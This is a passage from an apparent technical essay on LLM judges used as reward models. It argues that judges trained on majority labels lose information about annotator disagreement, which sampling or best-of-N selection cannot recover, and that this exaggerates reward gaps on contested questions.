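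If a judge trained on majority labels gives A a probability of 0.99, repeated sampling will produce almost nothing but A. The samples won't show how annotators split, because that information was lost in training. Even when the samples do vary, much of the variation may be noise, since *Rating Roulette* found that scores can be almost arbitrary from run to run.

Best-of-N also returns a single verdict. A scorer trained on the same gold labels will favor judgments for A on this item. A scorer that rewards good writing will pick the side with the more persuasive rationale, regardless of how many raters hold that view. Selecting training judgments by gold label doesn't help either, because it keeps only arguments for A.

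The loss of information matters most when the judge trains another model. If an answer's reward is the judge's probability that it is better, a probability of 0.6 for A makes its reward only 0.2 higher than B's. If the judge assigns 0.99 instead, the difference is 0.98, and a question that divides people affects the policy almost as strongly as one with a clear answer.
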